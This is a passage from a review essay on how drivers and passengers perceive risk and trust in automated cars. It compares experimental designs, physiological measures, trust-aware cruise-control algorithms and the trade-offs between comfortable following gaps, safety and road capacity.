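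A second part of the model predicts whether the person uses the automation. They keep it on if their trust is above a personal threshold, their perceived risk is below another, or their workload is above a third. Trust crossed its threshold in 9 of the 16 people, perceived risk in 5 (both did in two people), and workload in one. In four people, none of the three crossed its threshold. So some people seem to switch the automation off mainly because they stop trusting it, and others mainly because the road seems dangerous. A model with one fixed path from risk through trust to use could not represent this difference.

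The model does not test which comes first, because Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that trust and perceived risk have no effect on each other. They justify this with earlier work that found only a weak link between trust and workload, which is a different pair. In their model, the two move in opposite directions simply because construction zones affect both. To test the alternatives, one would add a term to each equation:

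next trust = a₁ × trust + **g × perceived risk** + b₁ × complexity + c₁

next perceived risk = a₂ × perceived risk + **h × trust** + b₂ × complexity + c₂

Let g be the effect of perceived risk on trust, and h the effect of trust on perceived risk. If g is negative and h is zero, perceived risk lowers trust. If h is negative and g is zero, low trust raises perceived risk. If both are negative, there is a feedback loop in which each worsens the other. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to allow these effects in later work.

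Knowing which rating changes first is not enough to estimate g and h. Perceived risk changes faster, so it would lead trust even if a shared cause were their only connection. The data would also have to include events that directly affect only one of them, and construction zones affect both.

The present model also predicts only moderately well. For 13 of the 16 people, it predicted use of the automation correctly more than 80% of the time, but two of those 13 never switched it on or off during the period analysed, so there were no changes to predict. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of the drive for seven people and used it to predict the second half. Its errors stayed within 10 points on all three ratings for only one of the seven.

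Its time scale is also too coarse to capture the effects of gaps and closing speeds. One participant whose data the paper describes gave seven ratings in about five minutes, roughly one every 40 s, and always while the car was standing still. A cut-in can be over in a few seconds, and by the next red light the trust and risk ratings would both already reflect how the person had interpreted it.

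## What can each experimental design show?

Researchers usually need a simulator to set the gap to the metre, since a crash there causes no injuries. On a motorway, they have to accept whatever gaps the traffic produces. The table compares the main designs by how much control they give over the gap and by what they measure.

| Design | What the researcher controls | Who judges | Real danger? | Trust measured? |
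|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison of short scenes | Gap and speeds, almost exactly | People imagining that they are driving | No | No |
| Crossed simulator conditions with ratings | Gap, other cars' braking, the automation's behaviour | Supervisors or passengers | No | Often, after each encounter |
| Online video clips | Everything on the screen | Viewers | No | Possible, but not in the large motorway survey |
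| Test track | The car's path and speed, staged hazards | Supervisors | Some | Rarely |
| Public road | The route and the automation's settings | Supervisors or passengers | Yes | Yes, at intervals |
| Questionnaire | Only the wording | People remembering or imagining | No | Yes |

Magnitude estimation and the method of limits work well for measuring how a feeling grows as the gap shrinks, because people compare scenes seconds apart. They show little about trust, because a scene lasting a few seconds gives people little of the automation's behavior to judge. Questionnaires reach hundreds of people and show which attitudes go together, but respondents aren't looking at a particular gap when they answer.

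In a crossed design, researchers combine every level of one factor with every level of another, such as three merging distances with three strengths of braking. They can then attribute differences in the ratings to particular factors. Full crossing is hard to achieve, though. In *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians* (Petit, Charron and Mars, 2021), 20 people rode in a simulated car that steered around pedestrians at 30 km/h. The researchers planned to cross four values of TTC with three sideways distances, but used only eight of the twelve combinations because the simulator moved the car unrealistically in the others. They varied seven factors in *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* (2023). Crossing seven factors fully takes 128 scenes, even with only two levels each.

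### Trust and perceived risk on a public road

Stapel, Gentner and Happee measured both judgements in real traffic for *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, which Toyota's European branch funded. Thirty people, 18 of whom had used ACC before, drove a 2020 Toyota Corolla 83 km near Delft and Rotterdam. The route included a quiet motorway, a busy one and a winding road with roundabouts. They drove both manually and with the automation, in random order. The ACC kept a THW of 1.8 s. The steering support pulled the car towards the middle of the lane but could not keep it there without the driver's help.

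Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked drivers how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, how much they trusted the automation. Drivers reported perceived risk by squeezing a small pressure sensor on their right thumb.

Trust in the automation averaged 75%, compared with 84% for trust in the situation. Only trust in the situation differed reliably between roads, and it was slightly lower on the busy motorway than on the quiet one. Questionnaire ratings of trust and perceived risk did not change reliably over the drive, and earlier experience with ACC made no reliable difference.

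The automation did make short gaps less frequent. On the quiet motorway, THW fell below 0.8 s about 81 times an hour in manual driving and 11 times with ACC. On the busy motorway, the figures were 66 and 42. ACC did not reliably change how often TTC fell below 3 s, and drivers reported about as much risk with the automation as without it. Stapel and colleagues conclude that ACC removes short headways, a danger hidden from drivers, but leaves the short TTCs that drivers notice.

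The ratings support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Drivers reported risk in 5.3% of the moments with a short TTC and 3.2% of those with a short headway, a small difference between two rare responses. Skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, is better evidence. It responded more strongly to a short TTC than to any other event, and not at all to a short headway.

### Why the thumb sensor worked badly

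Twenty-two of the 30 drivers had difficulty with the sensor. Fifteen sometimes forgot to press it, 15 sometimes pressed late, 5 pressed by accident and 6 found it distracting. In the merging experiment, peaks from a similar sensor matched the spoken ratings almost perfectly on average.

The tasks were very different. In the merging experiment, the car steered itself, an encounter came about once a minute, and a spoken question after each one reminded people what to rate. On the road, drivers steered in real traffic and disagreed with the steering support about three times a minute. Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers put safe driving before the rating task, and that people may not normally think about risk while driving.

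If drivers were too busy to press the sensor, the study missed risk that they felt, but if they weren't thinking about risk, a missing press may be accurate. The sensor data can't distinguish these explanations, and the experimenters didn't ask for a spoken risk rating after each event as a check.

In the steady-following experiments, people rated a headway of 0.5 s as dangerous when an experimenter asked about it. On the road, drivers often followed at less than 0.8 s and seldom reported anything. Asking may have drawn attention to a risk that people otherwise ignore. Drivers who choose a short headway themselves may also mind it less.

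### Where road and simulator agree

The road study's results fit those of the fog experiments, in which a more dangerous road barely lowered trust in the automation. Its skin conductance results also fit the simulator evidence that a shrinking gap adds to perceived risk. Pupil size and heart rate were poor measures of perceived risk in both settings.

Drivers who trusted the car more probably perceived less risk, as in the merging experiment. The paper's discussion reports a positive correlation between trust and perceived risk, but its conclusions report a negative one, which matches the earlier findings.

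With practice, trust rose by about a point out of ten over the 20 minutes of simulated merges, but did not reliably change over about an hour on the road. The simulated car never failed, whereas the Corolla's drivers mostly disagreed that the automation had always acted appropriately. They may have seen enough small faults to keep their trust from rising. Stapel and colleagues also think that an hour may have been too short for trust to change.

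The road study can't show how much trust a driver loses when the gap shrinks to 10 m, because the trust questions came every 40 seconds rather than after particular events.

### Separating gap, headway and time to collision

In the merging experiment, He and colleagues set the speed of all the cars to 100 km/h. At a constant speed, THW is proportional to the gap, so no analysis can show which of them people respond to. The speed varied a little when cars braked, but the correlation between the logarithms of gap and THW was still 0.97, so only about 6% of the variation in one was independent of the other.

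Varying own speed, gap and closing speed separately solves the problem. In this small design, each of these variables has two values, and the gap, time headway (THW) and time to collision (TTC) are the values at the end of the scene.

| Scene | Own speed | Gap | Closing speed | THW | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 m/s | 15 m | 3 m/s | 1.0 s | 5 s |
| B | 15 m/s | 15 m | 6 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
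| C | 15 m/s | 30 m | 3 m/s | 2.0 s | 10 s |
| D | 15 m/s | 30 m | 6 m/s | 2.0 s | 5 s |
| E | 30 m/s | 15 m | 3 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| F | 30 m/s | 15 m | 6 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| G | 30 m/s | 30 m | 3 m/s | 1.0 s | 10 s |
| H | 30 m/s | 30 m | 6 m/s | 1.0 s | 5 s |

An experiment at 30 m/s alone would have only scenes E to H, where a gap of 15 m always means a THW of 0.5 s and a gap of 30 m always means 1.0 s. With all eight, the comparisons become informative:

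- A and E have the same gap, closing speed and TTC. If E feels riskier, the reason is its shorter THW or its higher speed.
- A and H have the same THW and TTC, but the gap in H is twice as long. If people respond only to THW and TTC, as Kondoh's formula implies, the two scenes should get the same rating.
- A and B differ only in closing speed, and therefore in TTC.

The measures still overlap because time headway and time to collision both depend on the gap. In this design, the correlation between the logarithms of gap and time headway is 0.71, so about half of the variation in each is independent of the other. Scenes at 15 and 30 m/s with no lead car would show how much perceived risk comes from speed alone.

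Petit and colleagues' pedestrian experiment contains a small test of this kind. The car always drove at 30 km/h, but half of the pedestrians walked towards it and half walked in the same direction as the car. At a TTC of 2.0 s, the car was therefore about 19 m from the first group and 14 m from the second. Walking direction made no difference to the results, which suggests that passengers were judging time rather than distance.

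Occupants who brake can spoil the design, as in the merging experiment, because they change the closing speed themselves.

### Two answers from one person

He et al. asked aloud about danger and then, moments later, about trust. Anything that biases both answers, such as a bad mood or a wish to sound consistent, will make perceived risk and trust look more closely connected than they are.

A general good or bad feeling about the moment can create a large negative correlation between risk and trust ratings. Suppose this feeling accounts for half the variance in each rating, and a specific judgement of risk or trust accounts for the other half. A bad feeling raises the risk rating and lowers the trust rating, so the two ratings will correlate at −0.5 even if the specific judgements are unrelated. In the merging experiment, the correlation across single encounters was −0.65.

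Changing the order of the questions, as Kim and colleagues did, helps only a little, because a feeling that influences both answers would do so in either order. A safer method is to ask half of the participants only about risk and the other half only about trust, then compare the averages for each scene. One person's mood then can't affect both ratings, but researchers can no longer see how the two judgements are related within an individual.

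### Drivers, passengers and viewers

Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, had people rate the risk at the same 13 places along a 180 km route in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove the route, 10 rode as passengers and 14 watched video of it. Viewers gave the highest average ratings and drivers the lowest. The difference between drivers and viewers was statistically significant (p = 0.021), while the difference between drivers and passengers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.075).

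These were ordinary cars, and the groups were small. A researcher drove the passengers at or below the speed limit, whereas the drivers chose their own speed, so control was not the only difference. Still, the result suggests that in studies of automation, a passenger or an online viewer may rate a merge as riskier than a supervisor with a foot near the brake would.

Perceived control may affect the following distance people choose less than the speed they choose. In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna showed driving videos to 96 drivers and told half to imagine driving and half to imagine being a passenger. Those who imagined driving chose higher speeds, but the two groups did not differ significantly in following distance.

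The effect of having control is hard to test directly because people who have it also change the gap. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (2012), 27 people followed a car in a simulator, in clear weather and in fog, and either controlled the distance themselves or left it to a controller. They rated their feeling of risk throughout. If the gaps differ between manual and automated driving, a difference in the ratings could come from either the gap or who controls it. Researchers could avoid this by recording each supervisor's drive and replaying it to a passenger, so that both experience the same motion.

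### Danger that cannot hurt anyone

Starkey and Charlton's results, and earlier ones they cite, suggest that simulators make people overrate risk. In the earlier study, people rated photographs of roads as riskier than videos, and videos as riskier than the real drive. One possible reason is that real driving leaves less attention for thinking about risk. The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, so researchers can't simply add a correction to simulator ratings.

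van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, came closer to real conditions by replaying the recorded motion of a test-track drive in a moving simulator. Thirty-two people rode through a bend to a stop sign, in a calm or a more dynamic style, and turned a knob to show their comfort. In some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The braking was identical with and without the pedestrian.

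The pedestrian made no difference with the calm driving style but doubled the loss of comfort with the dynamic one. People therefore respond to what a crash would mean even in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt. The experimenters told participants, untruthfully, that the car might now hit the pedestrian, so that they would not assume every run would end well. One participant then found a run more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was the same run.

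The lack of real danger in a simulator is a bigger problem for measuring trust than for measuring perceived risk. If trust means willingness to be vulnerable, simulator participants risk little, so their trust ratings may mostly reflect how well the car seemed to perform. Road studies avoid this problem. In *Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle*, people rode in a Level 3 vehicle on open roads for 10 minutes and rated how risky its manoeuvres felt. But the gaps on such a ride depend on the traffic, and ethics committees would not let researchers create the dangerous gaps that would be most interesting to study.

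### Measures that do not rely on ratings

Braking revealed some of the distrustful drivers in the merging experiment, but drivers on the road also brake for many other reasons. Drivers in the Corolla reported risk in only 6.5% of their strong braking. On the winding road, drivers braked strongly more often with the automation than without it (69 times an hour against 44), because they used the brake pedal to switch it off before roundabouts. Foot position was also a poor sign of distrust. Drivers kept a foot on or above the pedals for about two thirds of the time with ACC on, and their foot position did not change with their trust from moment to moment.

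Takeovers are a poor measure of trust when the experiment forces them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 people drove with automation that would have hit a motorcyclist in every trial unless they steered away, and the instructions warned them that it might fail. Their takeovers show that they noticed the danger. How hard the driver and the automation pull against each other on the steering wheel may be a more useful measure, because it varies in degree. People who pulled harder against the automation felt that it understood them less.

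Skin conductance is the best bodily signal, but only when averaged over many events. In the Corolla, it could be distinguished from its level in ordinary driving in fewer than half of the risky events. In Petit and colleagues' simulator, 46% of the manoeuvres produced no response. The number of responses correlated with the passengers' own ratings, while their size depended on TTC, so the signal partly reflects felt risk but can't substitute for it. A neural network that van Elburg and colleagues trained to predict comfort had an average error of 1.7 points out of 10 when trained on skin conductance alone, and 1.3 when trained on the car's acceleration alone.

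Pupil size and heart rate are even weaker measures. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no significant relation between peaks in either signal and peak perceived risk. In Stapel and colleagues' on-road study, both signals responded to hard braking but not to the moments at which drivers reported risk. Ten of the 30 drivers couldn't wear the eye tracker because they needed their own glasses, and the researchers had to leave out tunnels. They also trained a neural network on ten-second recordings of skin conductance, pupil size and heart rate together, but it could not tell risky moments from ordinary driving and was right only 56% of the time even on its training data.

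Recording facial expressions works no better. Of the 24 people whose expressions van Elburg and colleagues could analyse, 15 showed no reaction to the dynamic drive with the pedestrian. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, and fear was never the main expression. Only one of the nine reacted as strongly the second time, which is a problem for experiments that repeat scenes.

Brain imaging is the least tested option. In *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023) shone near-infrared light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. In 20 people riding in a simulated automated car, oxygen levels rose as the traffic grew busier and rose further when a truck sped towards them. But everyone met the traffic conditions in the same order, with the truck last, and rated the risk only after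 the drive. The researchers also averaged the signal over 30-second blocks, far longer than most cut-ins. The rise could also come from greater mental effort.

None of these signals is specific to risk, and there is no comparable signal for trust. They are most useful for checking when people reacted. Measuring how much risk or trust they felt still requires a rating.

### Testing whether perceived risk carries the effect on trust

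A short, shrinking gap may raise perceived risk and lower trust. To test whether the higher perceived risk causes the lower trust, researchers need to change perceived risk while keeping the car's motion the same. Avetisyan and colleagues tried giving people crash statistics, which changed their trust before the ride but not the risk they reported after it. Using a pedestrian, as van Elburg and colleagues did, worked better because it changed the consequences of a crash.

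In car-following scenes, the lead vehicle could be a tanker marked as carrying fuel in some scenes and milk in others, with its size, its motion and the automation's response kept the same. Together with the eight scenes above, this would give two separate ways of raising perceived risk. A pilot study would first have to confirm that the fuel sign raises it.

Suppose that going from the mildest scene to the harshest raises perceived risk by 3 points and lowers trust by 1.5, and that the fuel sign raises perceived risk by 1 point. There are three possible outcomes:

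- If perceived risk carries the whole effect, the sign should lower trust by 0.5 points, the same ratio as for motion.
- If the sign doesn't lower trust, motion must affect trust by another route, probably through how well the car seemed to handle the scene.
- If the sign lowers trust by 0.2 points, perceived risk accounts for 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the 1.5 points, or 40%.

The calculation uses only averages, so different people can give the two ratings, which removes the shared-answer problem. But it assumes that the sign affects trust only through perceived risk. Someone might instead blame the automation for bad judgement in following a fuel tanker so closely. A separate question about how well the car performed would help detect this.

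To test the reverse direction, whether trust affects perceived risk, researchers could vary who made the gap short. Another driver cuts in for half of the participants, while for the other half the automated car closes up to the same gap by itself. If people blame the automation for this, trust should fall further in the second group. Both groups then rate the same final scene. If low trust raises perceived risk, the second group should rate that scene as more dangerous.

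Such a study would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people in each. Trust ratings in the merging experiment had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take about 200 people per group, several times the size of most of the simulator studies. Having each person rate several scenes would reduce the number, but trust lost in one scene could then carry over to the next.

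If participants rode as passengers without pedals, they would all experience the same motion. A smaller group of supervisors with a brake could show whether being able to brake changes the results. Researchers could also drive a few of the milder scenes on a test track, with a soft target in place of the tanker, and replay the recorded motion in the simulator. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how much they depend on the danger being real.

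## Should an automated car keep the gap that feels safe?

Engineers have to choose a gap before those experiments are done, because every car with ACC already keeps one. Findings about felt risk can inform the control software in three ways. The driver can choose a headway setting, which the car then holds. The software can set a limit on felt risk and rule out any action that would exceed it. Or it can treat felt risk as a penalty, add it to penalties for other things such as harsh braking, and pick the plan with the lowest total.

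### Settings, limits and costs

Most ACC systems on sale offer a few fixed headways, such as 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s. Controllers often add a standstill distance, so that the car doesn't stop bumper to bumper in a queue:

wanted gap = standstill distance + headway setting × own speed

*Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* (Ozkan and Ma, 2022) uses 5 m and 1.2 s. The table compares the resulting time headway (THW) with the shortest headways that Siebert and Wallis's median passenger found comfortable.

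| Speed | Wanted gap | Resulting THW | Comfortable, clear | Comfortable, fog | Comfortable, behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21.7 m | 1.56 s | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 38.3 m | 1.38 s | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
| 150 km/h | 55.0 m | 1.32 s | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s |

The standstill distance matters more at low speed, so the time headway lengthens as the car slows. Passengers wanted the same pattern, and such a rule would also help explain why automated vehicles now on the road keep longer headways at low speed. This rule would satisfy the typical passenger at all three speeds in clear weather, but at none of them behind a truck, because a setting does not account for what is ahead.

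A limit does respond to the vehicle ahead. One common way to impose it is a control barrier function, which restricts how quickly a safety margin may shrink. If the limit is a THW of 1.0 s, the margin is the gap minus the distance the car covers in one second. The rule might let this margin shrink by at most a fifth of its current size per second. In the worked example, a car at 27.8 m/s approaches a lead car at 22.2 m/s. At a gap of 55.6 m, the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At 41.7 m it must brake at 2.8 m/s², and at 27.8 m, where the margin is gone, it must brake at 5.6 m/s².

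A car that had obeyed the rule throughout would have slowed earlier and more gently, but a cut-in may suddenly leave it only 27.8 m behind the lead car. It would then brake hard, although 0.6 m/s² is enough to avoid contact if the lead car holds its speed. UC ITS's *Enhancing Control Barrier Functions for Human-Compatible Automated Vehicle Braking*, a University of California project planned for September 2025 to September 2026, addresses this problem. It starts from the premise that these functions formally guarantee safety but often produce braking that feels unnatural to human drivers, and it aims to retune them using models of how people slow down behind other cars.

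Treating felt risk as a cost to minimize is more flexible than setting a limit on it, because the car can accept slightly more felt risk to avoid much harsher braking. But the software must calculate felt risk for every plan it considers. PCAD needs about 3 ms per step for one merging vehicle, so comparing 100 plans of 30 steps each would take over 8 s, far too long for a car that replans several times a second. Kondoh's formula takes almost no time to compute, but it overstates the effect of closing speed and ignores everything outside the lane.

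### Controllers that estimate trust

In *Trust-Based and Individualizable Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hu and Wang (2021) build an estimate of the driver's trust into the controller. Ozkan and Ma trace the idea to the difference between what the automation does and what the driver expects, which in adaptive cruise control is a certain way of following. According to *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), the trust variable models how the driver perceives the car's performance, using quantities such as its distance and speed relative to other vehicles. Trust therefore rises when the car stays close to the desired gap and speed and falls when it strays from them.

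The controller is designed to keep that error small. Its "prescribed performance" method keeps following errors within a range the designer sets in advance. *An Improved Advanced Driver-Assistance System* also applies this approach to ACC. A control barrier function keeps trust above a chosen floor, as the one above does for headway. If the floor is 0.5 and estimated trust is 0.7, the same one-fifth fraction lets trust fall by at most 0.04 per second, and this limit shrinks as trust nears the floor. In He and colleagues' summary, the driver hands control to the ACC once its performance reaches a threshold.

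Ozkan and Ma spell out a rule of this kind, with a slow growth rate that they justify from Hu and Wang's work:

next trust = trust + 0.1 × performance, if performance is at least 0.8

next trust = trust − 0.1 × (1 − performance), if it is lower

Performance runs from 0 to 1, and the rule applies once per second. As an example for ACC, suppose that a driver wants a THW of 1.8 s and that performance is the actual THW divided by the wanted one. This is a simplification, because Ozkan and Ma measure performance by how predictable the car's accelerations are. At 1.5 s, performance is 0.83 and trust rises by 0.083 each second. At 1.2 s, performance is 0.67 and trust falls by 0.033 each second.

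The trust variable rises every second when the car follows at more than 1.44 s and falls when it follows at less, although nobody could feel the difference between 1.43 s and 1.45 s. None of the ratings described so far suggest such an abrupt change. The variable also has no upper limit, so two uneventful hours produce twice as much trust as one.

This approach disagrees more deeply with the Delft trust equation about steady gaps that are too short. If trust depends on the error between wanted and actual following, such a gap should gradually reduce it. The Delft equation predicts no loss unless the car closes on the one ahead or the lead car brakes. Saljoqi and colleagues' participants felt less safe with headways they hadn't chosen, but trusted the ACC more as they used it, which fits the Delft equation better. Only ratings from drivers can settle this. If the error-based model is wrong,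 a controller that relies on it would lengthen gaps unnecessarily to restore trust that drivers hadn't lost.

Ozkan and Ma tested their controller only in computer simulation, with a modelled human driver following the automated car. The driver model was fitted to recordings from a driving simulator, and its trust depends on how well it can predict what the automated car will do. The controller penalises unpredictability and keeps trust above a minimum. On a standard American highway test cycle, final trust rose from 44.4 to 53.4 when the controller gave predictability its full weight. This increase was close to inevitable because the controller minimised the same mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour that lowers trust in the model. It doesn't show that a real person would trust the car more.

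In *Variable trust control setting for autonomous vehicle highway navigation*, Pickering, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a "trust" setting that lets users adjust the boundary between their car and others, which is meant to make them feel in control. *Research on Vehicle Following and Overtaking Safety Distance Models* instead measured each driver's "trust level of driving" in real vehicles and simulators, then used it to adjust a formula for the safe distance. It aims to replace the fixed reaction times and braking rates that such formulas usually assume.

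In *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026), an automated truck follows one with a human driver and calculates a trust score for that driver. At the highest score it keeps a minimum gap, for example one based on a 1 s headway, and it adds distance as the score falls. The score reflects how reliable the lead driver seems, not how much a person trusts the automation, so the longer gap is a safety precaution rather than a way to make anyone more comfortable.

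### Comfort and road capacity

Longer gaps reduce the number of vehicles that fit on a road. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a pilot simulator experiment to find out how far automated cars could shorten the gap before people objected (*Tradeoffs between safe/comfortable headways versus mobility-enhancing headways in an automated driving environment*).

The participants were male students at Purdue University, divided into three groups by how cautiously they said they drove. Each participant first drove manually ten times and settled at a comfortable distance. A simulated Level 3 car then followed the vehicle ahead at five fixed gaps, with 50 tests per gap in each group. After each test, participants said whether they had felt any discomfort and, if so, whether they had wanted to take over. The thresholds in the table are the gaps at which half of the answers would be yes.

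The last two columns show how many vehicles per hour one lane would carry if every car were 4.7 m long, travelled at 100 km/h and kept the same gap. Each figure is 100,000 ÷ (gap in metres + 4.7), calculated from the published thresholds rather than simulated traffic.

| Group | Gap in manual driving | Discomfort threshold | Takeover threshold | Vehicles per hour at manual gap | Vehicles per hour at discomfort threshold |
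|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 23.5 m | 22.7 m | 15.7 m | 3,540 | 3,660 |
| Neutral | 42.8 m | 40.8 m | 30.4 m | 2,110 | 2,200 |
| Cautious | 66.3 m | 60.0 m | 37.4 m | 1,410 | 1,550 |

Discomfort began at gaps only slightly shorter than those people chose for themselves. If automated cars shortened their gaps to that point, lane capacity would rise by 3% to 10%. Shortening them to the takeover threshold would add far more (about 70% for the cautious group), but drivers would want to switch the automation off half of the time, and the gain would disappear. Li and colleagues cite research in which less cautious following by automated cars, with headways of 0.6 s instead of 1.8 s, contributed to a 15% reduction in delay. At 100 km/h, 0.6 s is 17 m, which only the confident group would usually tolerate.

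A slightly shorter gap also made people much more likely to want to take over. Confident drivers wanted to do so in 2 of 50 tests at 18 m and in 49 of 50 at 13 m. Shortening the gap by a few metres to gain a little capacity could therefore make most users want to take over.

The thresholds are uncertain. Li and colleagues report the number of tests but not how many people took them, and they didn't vary speed. The gaps they presented to the neutral and cautious groups averaged 35 and 50 m, well below the 43 and 66 m that these groups chose. People tend to judge a stimulus against others they just saw, so a set of mostly short gaps may have made the longer ones seem generous. The largest difference in the table is between groups, which suggests that one headway for everyone would either alarm cautious drivers or use more road space than confident ones need.

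### When feeling safe is misleading

A gap that feels comfortable can be unsafe because people don't always feel danger where it exists. The clearest example is slow closing. Suppose a Level 2 car follows at 27.8 m and 100 km/h, and a sensor fault makes it creep up on the lead car at 1 m/s. By Kondoh's detection threshold of 0.07 per second, the driver would notice the looming only after more than 13 s, when the gap had shrunk to about 14 m and the THW to 0.5 s. The cars would still be 14 s from contact at that closing speed, but if the lead car braked hard, the driver would have almost no time to react.

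Drivers in the Corolla study often followed at less than 0.8 s on the road and seldom reported any risk. A driver might still notice sooner that the lead car looks close, but this evidence gives little reason to rely on it.

A short gap can also be less dangerous than it feels. If an automated car and the car ahead both travel at 100 km/h and brake equally hard, an automated car that responds in 0.2 s would lose 5.6 m of its gap. It could follow with a 0.5 s gap, which people rate as dangerous, and still stop 8 m behind the lead car.

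That calculation assumes equal braking. If the lead car can brake at 8 m/s² and the following car at only 6 m/s², the following car needs another 16 m, which brings the minimum gap to about 22 m, or 0.78 s. In a Level 2 car, the driver must also brake if the automation fails to. A driver who takes 1.2 s to react needs at least 33 m, even with equal braking, so one who feels uneasy at 0.5 s is right to think they couldn't step in soon enough. A passenger in a car that needs no human backup may feel uneasy at a gap the car can handle safely.

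Drivers who trust a car only because it feels comfortable can end up trusting it more than its performance justifies. A long gap gives the car more time to correct its mistakes, so drivers are less likely to notice them. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a malfunction did not affect drivers' trust in ACC at long gap settings. The truck platooning work assumes in its model that human drivers drive better when they trust the truck behind, but acknowledges that some may become too relaxed and less vigilant.

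People may not change how they use an automated car even after their opinion of it has been corrected. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 42 people watched 30 videos of takeover situations in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Their reported trust quickly adjusted to the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still reflected whether the experimenters had initially led them to trust the system too much or too little.

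### The cost of a car that feels unsafe

How safe a gap feels still matters, because a driver frightened by a harmless gap may brake unnecessarily, creating a hazard for the car behind, or may stop using the system. Li and colleagues cite a simulator study in which each additional point of trust was associated with drivers activating the automation in 15% more situations.

Not using ACC can also make driving less safe. In the Corolla study, drivers on the quiet motorway had far fewer very short headways with ACC than when driving manually. Someone who switches ACC off because its 1.8 s gap feels wrong may well follow more closely than the car did.

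The two concerns are compatible if they determine different parts of the gap. The car's response time and braking ability, the road surface and the role of the human set a minimum, which comfort ratings should not lower. At 100 km/h, the confident students' discomfort threshold of 22.7 m is a THW of 0.82 s, which is barely above the minimum in the unequal-braking example and short enough to incur a fine in Germany. Above the minimum, felt risk is a good reason to lengthen the gap, though longer gaps reduce road capacity.

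For trust to be calibrated, the car's behaviour or display should make the driver less relaxed in situations the car handles poorly, such as encounters with stationary vehicles for some systems, even if that lowers satisfaction. A controller that only maximises trust, or keeps it above a minimum, isn't designed to do this. It would also need an estimate of how reliable the car is in the current situation, and would have to raise or lower trust to match that estimate.

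### Explaining what the car is about to do

Displays and sounds can change felt risk and trust without changing how the car drives. All four interfaces in the Delft merging experiment by Kim and colleagues showed the surrounding traffic, with or without sound, and two also announced the car's next manoeuvre. According to He's thesis, spoken information about manoeuvres was particularly effective.

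*How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2024) reports a second Delft experiment, which tested other sounds while participants did a task that occupied their eyes and hands, as people might at Level 3. The car announced its manoeuvres visually, either without sound or with one of two sounds: an ordinary notification or a sound that seemed to come from a particular direction. Every version raised trust, acceptance, awareness of the situation and the sense of control without a significant change in overall workload. Sound increased the benefit, but the two kinds differed little, and which worked better depended on the manoeuvre. Sound probably helps because someone looking at a phone can't see a display on the dashboard.

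Earlier research seems to disagree about what to announce. *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes experiments in which drivers preferred messages about why the car was acting and often found messages about how it was acting redundant. A driver who can feel the car braking learns little from a spoken message about it. The Delft interfaces announced the car's next move, which drivers could not yet feel, so timing may matter as much as content. The earlier interfaces were also very simple, with brief spoken messages or only the positions of obstacles.

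A display can also help calibrate trust if it shows what the car has failed to detect. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected* tested three displays for adaptive cruise control in a simulator. One showed only whether the system was on, another whether it was tracking a vehicle, and the third which vehicle it was tracking. Only the third would alert a driver that the car was tracking a vehicle in the wrong lane. The experiment also compared ordinary adaptive cruise control with a cooperative version that exchanges speed and braking data with other vehicles. When the radar lost the lead car on a curve, the cooperative version accelerated and braked less aggressively, and drivers trusted it more. Smoother control may therefore have raised trust where the radar was weakest.

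Reassurance, like a comfortable gap, can raise trust in a car without making it more capable. Correa-Jullian and colleagues' participants trusted a car more when it warned them to brake, although it made the same following error with and without the warning. The extra trust may have been deserved, since a car that reports its errors is safer to supervise. But a voice that calmly announced every merge, including those the car was about to handle badly, would create unwarranted trust. In Kim and colleagues' merging experiment, the interfaces helped consistently across encounters, but in the most critical ones drivers still didn't feel entirely safe or trust the automation completely.
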